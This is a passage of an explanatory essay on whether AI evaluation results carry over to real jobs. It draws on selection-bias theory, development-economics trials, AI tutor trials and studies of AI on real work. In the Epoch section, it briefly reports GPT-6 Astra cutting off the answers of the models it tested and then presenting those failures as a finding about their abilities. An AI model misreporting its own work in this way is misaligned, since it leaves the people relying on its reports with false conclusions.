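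Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with two models that produce identical data but imply different effects in the target setting. For example, suppose office staff give the system the half of the work they think suits it, do the rest themselves, and everything turns out acceptable. The system might have handled the other half just as well, or failed at all of it. The records would be the same in both cases, but giving the system all the work would lead to a success rate of 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

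### When testers choose tasks that models fail

Testers also create differences by the way they choose tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim's 2014 paper covers only "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". The man-made ones matter a great deal for AI, because testers can't distinguish models with a test that every model passes. Testers therefore look for tasks that models fail, as Benchek and colleagues did when they chose companies for APEX-Accounting.

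Suppose a job has 100 tasks and a system succeeds on 80 of them. Testers build a suite from all 20 failures and 20 of the successes, chosen in proportion to the kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Successes on the job | Successes in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 48 of 50 (96%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Unclear | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The system scores 50% on the suite. Reweighting the suite's success rates to match the job's equal mix of clear and unclear tasks raises the estimate only to 58%, because the selection lowered the success rate within each kind of task and reweighting doesn't correct for that.

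Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove that no method can undo this kind of selection from the selected data alone. The same 40 results could come from a random sample of tasks in a job where the system actually succeeds half the time. Collecting more tasks by the same rule doesn't help, and neither does randomising who does them. Economists sometimes get round such problems by assuming a particular form for the equations. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), selection in a model of women's labour supply can't be corrected without such assumptions.

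The ratio between two groups' odds of success stays the same when work is selected by outcome, as long as the same selection rule applies to both groups. Suppose a firm keeps records of every unacceptable piece of work but only a quarter of the acceptable ones. The system produced 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable pieces, and people produced 180 and 20. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for the system and 9 to 1 for people, so people's odds are 2.25 times as high. The records contain 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable pieces from the system, and 45 and 20 from people, so the ratio is still 2.25. A test suite built from one system's failures doesn't apply the same rule to every system, so it makes that system look worse than its rivals.

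The simplest remedy is for testers to publish what they left out. If they report that they kept every failure but only one in four successes, readers can count each success four times and recover the original 80% success rate.

Outside data can also help when testers choose tasks for a new model based on an older model's results. Suppose the older model passed 60 of a job's 100 tasks, and testers keep the 40 it failed and a random 10 of the 60 it passed. The new model passes 20 of the 40 and 9 of the 10, for a score of 58%. But because the older model passed 60% of the whole job, the new model's expected pass rate on the whole job is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%.

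This calculation is a special case of a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues. The theorem requires a recorded feature, here the older model's result, that fully explains any link between a task's selection and the new system's success, and it requires knowing how common that feature is in the whole job. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) combines biased results with outside data in the same way for experiments. If the testers had kept only the tasks that the older model failed, overlap would also be missing, and the new system's success rate on the job could be anything from 20% to 80%.

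### Four ways in which settings differ

Boyarsky and colleagues draw on Egami and Hartman's taxonomy, in which a study and its target can differ in their populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For a test suite, the population includes the tasks and any people involved, and the treatment is the AI system.

| Dimension | Possible difference between test and job | What could justify carrying the result over |
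|---|---|---|
| Populations | More unclear tasks at work | Reweighting, if the test has enough of each kind |
| Treatments | A newer model, or a smaller budget per task | Testing the version that the firm will use |
| Outcomes | A grader's verdict instead of a client's | Evidence of how the two are related |
| Contexts | Colleagues to ask, and untidy records | Tests in settings that differ in these respects |

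Whether a feature belongs to the population or the context depends on the study. If some tasks in a suite come with complete files and others don't, completeness is a feature of tasks, and the firm can reweight by it. If every task comes with complete files, completeness is part of the context, and the firm can't learn from the suite how much it matters.

The dimensions also help classify threats. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about unrepresentative participants, short artificial tasks, settings very unlike real use, and AI systems that change rapidly. The first two concern populations, the third concerns contexts, and the last concerns treatments. Reweighting might correct for unrepresentative participants, but it can't convert results for an older model into results for a newer one.

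### Does anyone know enough to draw the diagram?

Before using any of these formulas, an analyst has to decide which mechanisms might differ between the two settings. One could reasonably object that nobody knows enough to draw the diagram. Success in an office may depend on how people phrase requests, how old the files are, who is available to answer questions, and much else that nobody has written down. Researchers also don't fully understand why an AI system succeeds on one task and fails on a similar one.

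Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method needs such knowledge, but argue that any serious attempt to infer causes from observations needs much the same. They also think listing threats is popular because it is safe. Stating an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A list of threats never justifies carrying a result over. Someone who lists ten threats and then cites the suite's 80% success rate as the rate on the job has assumed that none of the threats matters.

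This is a good reply to anyone who intends to use the result anyway, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and a diagram can make a guess look rigorous. An analyst can easily leave out an arrow from S, and that may be enough to produce a formula. For most office work, a cautious analyst would have to draw an arrow from S to success, and the theory would then usually imply that the suite can't provide the answer. That is still useful to know, because it shows that the firm should collect its own data instead of adjusting the score.

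The firm can also test some of the assumptions, such as the assumption that the system's success rate on clear tasks is the same in the suite and at the firm. If the system succeeds on 90% of clear tasks in the suite, it should succeed on about 45 of 50 clear tasks drawn at random from the firm's own work. If it succeeds on only 30, the assumption is wrong. If it succeeds on 44, the assumption looks reasonable, but this doesn't show how the system will do on unclear tasks.

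A firm willing to try 50 tasks might be willing to try 100 drawn at random from the whole job, which would give it a success rate accurate to within about ten percentage points without a diagram. Transport formulas are more useful where such a trial is impractical, perhaps because clients take a year to respond or the claim covers thousands of firms.

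## What did trials in development economics teach about carrying results elsewhere?

From the 1990s, development economists such as Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer ran randomised trials of textbooks, small loans and extra teachers, often with one charity in one district. Governments and donors then wanted to know whether the programmes would work elsewhere. Economists have since repeated some of these trials enough times to check.

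### The dispute over randomised trials

In a trial of extra teachers, researchers choose by lottery which schools get one. The two groups of schools differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough difference in later test scores is good evidence that the extra teachers caused it, at least in those schools at that time.

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argued that many researchers expect too much of trial results. An estimate applies only to the people or schools in the trial, and anyone who extends it to others has to justify doing so, even if those others belong to the population from which the researchers drew their sample.

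Deaton and Cartwright's main reason is that a cause usually works only together with other conditions, which they call support factors. An extra teacher can raise scores only if somebody pays her, the head gives her a class and the pupils turn up. They illustrate this with an absurd machine in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A trial in the house with the machine would correctly show that flying kites sharpens pencils, but the result would not hold in houses without it.

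Suppose an extra teacher raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations (SD) where the head gives her a class of her own, and has no effect elsewhere. If half the heads in a trial do this, the average effect is 0.2 SD. In a district where only a tenth of heads do it, the average effect is 0.04 SD. The transport formula would give the right answer only if the researchers had recorded what the heads did. Deaton and Cartwright therefore want trials to be part of a larger research programme that finds out "why things work".

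Guido Imbens had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). He argued that a study with a doubtful causal claim adds little to a policy debate, while a credible result from an unusual setting should be taken seriously. In a 2018 commentary on Deaton and Cartwright, he was more optimistic than they were about how researchers use trials.

Banerjee and Duflo replied differently in *The Experimental Approach to Development Economics* (2009), arguing that studies without randomisation also take place in particular settings and so have the same problem. With enough trials in enough different places, economists could learn how effects vary, whereas repeating a biased comparison may only repeat the bias. Deaton later wrote in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that the two sides had learned from each other, "at least to an extent".

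Both replies defend trials as a way of learning about causes, which Deaton and Cartwright mostly accept. Neither helps a minister who has one good trial from abroad and some flawed data from home. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, asked which of the two the minister should use. The expected squared error of either estimate is

bias² + sampling variance.

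The bias in the home data comes from comparing people who chose the programme with people who didn't, while the bias in the foreign trial is the difference between the true effects in the two countries. Pritchett and Sandefur compared these errors for several programmes, including microcredit (small loans to poor households). The home comparison, though flawed, came closer to the truth than the foreign trial. Adding more foreign trials reduced the home comparison's advantage but did not necessarily reverse it.

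With AI too, test results and a firm's own records can be wrong by similar amounts. In the invented office example, the test suite overstated the system's success rate on the job by 25 percentage points, and the office's own records overstated it by 23. Unlike the minister, though, a firm can often avoid choosing between the two by cheaply trying the system on a random sample of its own work.

### How well one trial predicts the next

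In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) collected about 15,000 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme. She grouped them by programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment, and tested how well the studies in a group predicted one another. In the median group, a prediction had the right sign 61% of the time. When she predicted a study's result from the group's average effect, the typical error was about 2.5 times that average. If a programme raised test scores by 0.10 SD on average, a forecast of 0.10 SD for the next study would typically be off by about 0.25 SD.

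Results can differ between places because the programme works differently or because each trial is imprecise. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, separated the two for seven trials of microcredit. A simple version of her model gives the estimate from place *k* as

*y*ₖ = τ + *u*ₖ + *e*ₖ.

Here τ is the average effect across places, *u*ₖ is the difference between the true effect in place *k* and that average, and *e*ₖ is sampling error. We can estimate how large *e*ₖ should be from the size of each trial, and any remaining variation in the results must come from *u*ₖ.

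Meager found that about 60% of the variation between the estimates of microcredit's effects was sampling error. If all the trials were equally precise, a country whose estimate was 100 units above the average would probably have a true effect only about 40 units above it. The true effects therefore varied less between countries than the estimates did, and they were small.

Boyarsky and colleagues, who also used loan trials in seven countries, could not predict Morocco's result precisely enough to be useful. The two conclusions differ because Meager's model treats the countries as draws from one distribution, so a new country is unlikely to be very unusual. Boyarsky and colleagues allowed that Morocco's lending conditions might make it unusual. A forecaster who knows of no important difference between the new place and the old ones can reasonably use Meager's approach.

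Her warning also applies to AI. If a system succeeds on 60% of one firm's 20 tasks and 75% of another's, chance alone could easily explain the gap. Some of the noise comes from variation between a system's attempts at the same task, which testers can remove by rerunning it. They can reduce the rest only by adding more tasks, or more people if people are part of the study.

### Why the first sites can mislead

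Banerjee and Duflo's remedy of running more trials works best if the trial sites are typical. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a case where they weren't. The company Opower sends households letters that compare their energy use with their neighbours'. Electricity and gas suppliers tested the letters in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million American households.

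Allcott used detailed household data from large randomised trials at the first 10 sites to predict the energy savings at the next 101. The predictions were substantially too high, even after adjusting for the recorded differences between households. Suppliers in environmentally minded areas had joined earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Suppliers also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save.

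An AI developer's first customers may be unusual in similar ways. A firm that volunteers for a pilot probably has tidy records, staff who like new software and a task that suits the system. Its results would then overstate what the average firm can expect.

Testers of AI can partly avoid this problem. They can test a system on past work from firms that never bought it, whereas Opower couldn't send letters on behalf of a supplier that hadn't joined. But such tests don't show how the firm's staff would use the system. Test suites can also be biased in the opposite direction from pilots, because their makers often keep the tasks that models fail.

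### Who runs the programme

An earlier trial in western Kenya had found that extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores. The Kenyan government later planned to hire such teachers nationwide, and *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of that plan in 192 schools. A lottery decided which schools got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, which got one through the government and which got none.

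Contract teachers hired by the charity raised scores by about 0.18 SD, but those hired by the government on identical contracts had no effect. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap. The evidence pointed instead to opposition from officials and politicians, which delayed the programme and changed how people understood the contracts. The earlier trial's finding was correct for teachers hired by a charity, but there was no proposal for a charity to hire them nationwide.

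Understanding why a result failed to carry over can help to correct the failure. The Indian charity Pratham had good results when volunteers taught children by level instead of age. *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) reports that government teachers in two states were trained in the method but did not adopt it. In Haryana, the researchers then tried a version with a dedicated hour each day and support from government staff, which raised language scores by 0.15 SD. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's volunteers ran intensive camps in schools, which raised language scores by 0.70 SD.

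Moving an AI model from the developer's engineers to a customer's IT department is like moving a program from a charity to a government. The engineers choose the prompts, connect the files and notice when something breaks. The IT department may do all of this worse, even with the same model.

An AI model is easier to hold constant than a teacher. Bold and colleagues had to check whether the charity had hired better teachers. Two firms can run the same model with the same settings, so if their results differ by more than chance, the cause must be the work or the surroundings. This comparison fails if the developer quietly updates the model for one firm before the other.

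### Effects that change at scale

A programme can also help the people in a trial at the expense of those outside it. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested for this with a trial of job counselling for educated young people in France. They varied the share of jobseekers who got counselling across 235 local labour markets, from none to all. Counselled jobseekers were more likely to find stable work within eight months, but this was partly because they took jobs that others would have got, and the net benefit was very small.

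AI could have the same effect wherever people compete. An applicant who uses it to write a better cover letter may get an interview that someone else would have had, but the employer still holds the same number of interviews if every applicant uses it. A firm can also run into a limit when it expands its own use of AI, because a senior accountant may catch every mistake in five AI-prepared reconciliations a day but miss many in fifty.

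Copying an AI model avoids one common cause of disappointing results at scale. A government that hires thousands of teachers may run out of good ones, while every copy of a model is equally capable. But the copies also share the same weaknesses, so a thousand of them doing bookkeeping may all misclassify the same kind of cost, where human bookkeepers would make different mistakes.

### Results that nobody sees

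Even if every trial is sound, the published results may be misleading. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.10 SD, and many teams run trials with a standard error of 0.10. If journals publish only positive results that are significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate has to exceed 0.196 to be published. About 17% of the trials would be published, and their estimates would average about 0.25, two and a half times the true effect. Economists try to prevent this by registering their trials and planned analyses in advance, so that others can see when a result is missing.

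An AI developer can select results in the same way, by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Outsiders can check for this better than readers of economics journals can, because they can run a released model on new tasks themselves. But they can't run a private version or repeat a developer's unpublished study of how customers fared with the system.

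### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 raise the same dispute about AI. Each gave students access to an AI tutor, and the average effects ranged from a large gain to a large loss.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone. In each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the mathematics classrooms to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced a topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. A local monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. Teachers in both groups had received the same training, so the training alone can't explain the difference between them.

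In Tennessee, students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose which grades in each school would spend these sessions practising on the website Khan Academy. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available next to each problem and gave hints instead of answers.

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the University of Maryland wanted to know whether its own AI study assistant worked before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly chose which instructors would add the assistant to their courses. Students could choose whether to use it.

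| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Middle schoolers behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit of randomisation | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median student sent messages on 33% of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
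| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Outcome | Mathematics test written for the trial | District's mathematics test | Final grades |
| Average effect (SD) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | −0.37 in matching courses, −0.29 in all |

The Tennessee result shows how much the choice of figure matters. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the developer's founder, says he wants to "anchor on" a larger number, 0.14 SD, which is Oreopoulos and Low's estimate for a full year of active participation in the second year. A district deciding whether to adopt the programme also needs the lower figure, which includes students who left the remedial sessions.

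### Which explanations can the data separate?

Chance could explain the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. The difference is about 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval roughly −0.04 to 0.44), using Oreopoulos and Low's estimate of 0.062 SD for both years together. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Sierra Leone and Maryland.

The size of a standard deviation also differs between groups, because it depends on how widely each group's scores are spread, so 0.1 SD isn't the same amount of learning everywhere. Even within Tennessee, the second-year effect is 0.084 SD when measured against the spread among all students in the schools and 0.116 SD when measured against the spread in the control group.

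Students in Sierra Leone also spent more time with the software, with classrooms averaging about 15 hours on Gemini in eight weeks, while treated students in Tennessee averaged 10.8 hours on Khan Academy in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.008 SD per hour that year. At that rate, 15 hours would have produced about 0.12 SD, half of Sierra Leone's effect. But the hours are hardly comparable, since students in Tennessee spent most of theirs without conversing with the tutor. Only 14.5% of the messages they sent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

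Prior skill may explain less than it first appears to, because the two trials measured it against different averages. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each standard deviation by which a student started above the average. The Tennessee students started about 0.67 SD below their schools' average. Applying the Sierra Leone relation gives 0.26 − 0.67 × 0.195, or about 0.13 SD, which is closer to the actual result. But this calculation treats a student who is behind in Tennessee as equal to one who is behind in Port Loko, the district where the Sierra Leone trial took place. If the Tennessee student knows more mathematics than the average student in Port Loko, the adjustment should raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

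The results may also depend on what students would have had without the tutor. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, by contrast, at least some control sessions already used other practice software. A tutor of the same quality could therefore help students more in Sierra Leone, but neither trial tested this by varying what the control group received.

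The two school trials don't isolate the effect of the AI either. In Sierra Leone, students in the Gemini lessons also used tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure. In Tennessee, students got a different practice programme along with the AI tutor, and Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of the gain to the practice. A related experiment in the same county, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, separated the two by giving more than 6,000 students the same practice software and randomly switching AI support on or off. Students with AI answered more accurately but got through fewer questions. According to Oreopoulos and Low, AI support's effect on a test a week later was positive but small and imprecise.

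The Maryland result is the hardest to attribute to AI tutoring. If the tool affected only the 15% of students who used it, an average loss of 0.29 SD across all students would mean an average loss of about 1.9 SD among users, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the third percentile. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) notes that about 40% of users had only one session, and that only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students instead of answering directly. He thinks the large negative effects are implausible.

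If the loss is real, something else must account for most of it. Instructors with the tool may have taught differently, or the lottery may have produced unequal groups of instructors. Recorded participation in online activities fell by 0.90 SD, which might mean students had stopped engaging. But the measure includes quizzes and assignments, so it would also fall if instructors with the tool happened to set fewer of them. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university was still holding off on a wider release.

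Another trial makes it unlikely that AI simply harms learning at university. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages.

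Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the tools. This is plausible, but their classes also differed from Maryland's. Most were in applied science and mathematics, and the researchers measured learning with supervised examinations instead of course grades. Maryland's instructors could also choose materials and settings for their tool, though few changed the default mode.

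The three trials found larger effects where students had more support for using the tutor. In Sierra Leone, students had scheduled time with the tutor, and the teacher and the monitor encouraged them to use it. In Tennessee, students had time set aside but had to start most conversations themselves, and in Maryland even opening the tool was up to them. But this pattern can't establish that support factors explain the difference in effects, because three trials allow only two independent comparisons and the trials differ in at least seven respects.

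Direct tests of one support factor, help with using the software, had mixed results. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 Indian government schools that all had access to Khan Academy, and found large learning gains from stronger support for using it (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), human tutors sat with young children to encourage them to use an AI reading tutor. The children used it for one to four minutes more per week, but their reading did not improve.

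A school district may do better with its own flawed data than with a better study from elsewhere, as Pritchett and Sandefur would predict. Barshay describes 6,000 students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. They may already have been more motivated, so the true effect is probably smaller. If so, 0.11 is a better estimate for Deer Valley than the 0.26 from Sierra Leone, even though the Sierra Leone study was much better designed.

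### Testing a system that will soon be replaced

A government that reads about Kenya's contract teachers can still hire similar teachers years later, but AI systems change faster than researchers can finish a trial. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, because Google kept to its normal update schedule. The measured effect therefore can't be attributed to either model alone. Maryland's tool used GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when Liu and colleagues published their results.

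Findings about how people behave may stay true longer than findings about a particular model. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically as students started working, in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. If students don't want to discuss their mistakes, a model that explains mathematics better may not help them much, though one that can speak or watch them work might.

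Researchers can also keep a trial open and add new AI systems as they become available. *StudentBench* (2026) does this with tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. AI and human tutoring have produced equivalent gains so far. This design keeps the evidence on AI tutors current, but only for students who take part in a tutoring study, so a school would still have to find out whether its own students would use an AI tutor.

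## How do AI systems fare on real work judged by its own standards?

Testers can make the test more like the job instead of adjusting its results to suit the job. They can keep the tasks and have the people who would receive the work judge it, or they can take the tasks from work that somebody needed done. Most studies of real work change both the tasks and the judge, so a low score could be due to either. The research organisation METR kept the tasks and changed only the judge.

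### Code that passes its tests

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are problems that people reported in 12 open-source software projects. A system must fix each problem by changing the project's code, and an automatic grader then runs tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. The projects' own standard is stricter. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

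In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most had passed the automatic tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, which seems fair because maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where a valid fix had failed the tests.

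The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so even merged work may be rejected by a second reviewer. METR treated this as a measure of noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

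Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. They accepted roughly 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, which would mean just under 60% of those changes were good. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad changes, the share of good ones is (40 − 10)/(68 − 10), or about half. The adjustment is useful only for comparing AI with people. A maintainer who wants to know how many AI changes she would merge on first reading needs the unadjusted 23%.

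The adjusted gap was 18 points for one project, 23 for another and 43 for the third. The last two had only one maintainer each in the study, so we can't tell whether the differences come from the projects or the maintainers.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the reported problem even though they passed the tests. More thorough tests would catch more of the faulty changes, but they wouldn't detect code that works but is hard to maintain. The models also failed in different ways. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 barely more often than those from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

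METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was also artificial, since maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and METR made acceptance easier by telling them to ignore missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistake.

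The choice of judge also affects time horizons. By the automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but by the maintainers' decisions, the figure was about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, used 18 tasks from two other large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its code changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

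These changes still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for the whole task. (The estimate is subjective and doesn't come from the projects' maintainers.)

The maintainers' higher acceptance rate in 2026 doesn't show that AI had improved. The earlier study had much larger changes and required tests and documentation, and 15 changes are too few to give a precise rate.

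### Paid freelance projects

Software is unusual in having automatic tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI can complete in fields including animation, architecture and product design. Most of its 240 projects are samples of past work that freelancers on the platform Upwork sold to the researchers for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed and the product the freelancer made. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

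An AI system gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The system succeeds if most of them judge that its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of successes the automation rate.

They first tried detailed checklists, but found that a product could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. For example, a logo can have the right name, colours and dimensions and still be ugly. The evaluators therefore judge each product as a whole and write down their reasons.

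In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the worst had 0.8%. The gap was only about four of the 240 projects, so the ranking meant little. The projects Manus succeeded on were also cheaper than average. Professionals had charged a total of $1,720 for them, about 1.2% of the price of the whole collection.

Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and code for interactive charts.

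The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their scores were right. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The extreme faults in many products are better evidence that the low scores were right. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI produces more complex work.

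Scores have since risen a long way. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, so the lead of about 20 points is much too large to be luck.

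The rise came from changes to the test setup as well as from better models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each product until the agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget for Claude Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median professional's price.

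A system that matches professionals on 41.3% of these projects can't necessarily do 41.3% of freelance work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which could make AI look better than it is. It also leaves out back-end programming, which AI might do well but evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Freelancers chose which samples to sell, so some may have picked work they were proud of, which would make the samples harder to match.

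A client would also have to identify the good products. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes per product on average, but they could compare each one with the professional's version.

### An automatic judge for the same projects

Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the system's work. The center set the judge's threshold so that it passed about the same share of four older models' products as people had, roughly 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

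| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The tasks and the products were the same, so the whole difference came from the judge. It ranked the models almost as people did, but it roughly doubled or tripled the newer models' success rates. Lyu and Thompson found much the same with workplace tasks. Here, though, the judge's success rates had been accurate for the earlier models.

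GPT-5.5's work on an architecture project suggests why. The brief called for a picture of the redesigned room, and GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see the model's flaws, but the AI judge would have to operate the design software properly, which AI systems are still bad at. As systems produce more convincing pictures, a judge that can't inspect the work behind them will probably become more lenient, even if nobody changes the judge.

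### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI's staff judged work that they would otherwise have done themselves, whereas evaluators who imagine a reasonable client don't have to use the result. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier attempt in which a researcher at Epoch AI tried AI agents on three tasks, mostly his own, and the agents failed all three.

The larger trial, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

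Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying an average of 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35% may also be the harder part, since models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments.

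In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader with a checklist might still have given it points for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear conclusion, even though the conclusion was wrong. In the design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

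Hong and colleagues removed basic charts from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this task. Counting it as a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise the average only to about 68%. But if testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the job.

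Epoch is a small research organisation that studies AI, so its tasks may suit AI better or worse than other office work. The trial's advantage is that the judges knew exactly what they would have done with the result and didn't have to guess what a client might think.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies and asked the researchers behind those studies to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can write and run all the code for a study without producing research that an expert in the question would accept. A grader that checked only whether the code ran would have missed this.

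### Reading what an agent did

A score also doesn't show why a system failed. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend open-world evaluations, which give an agent one long task in a real setting and study in detail how it approaches the task. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Much of the evidence comes from the agent's log, which records its actions, its written reasoning and what was on its screen.

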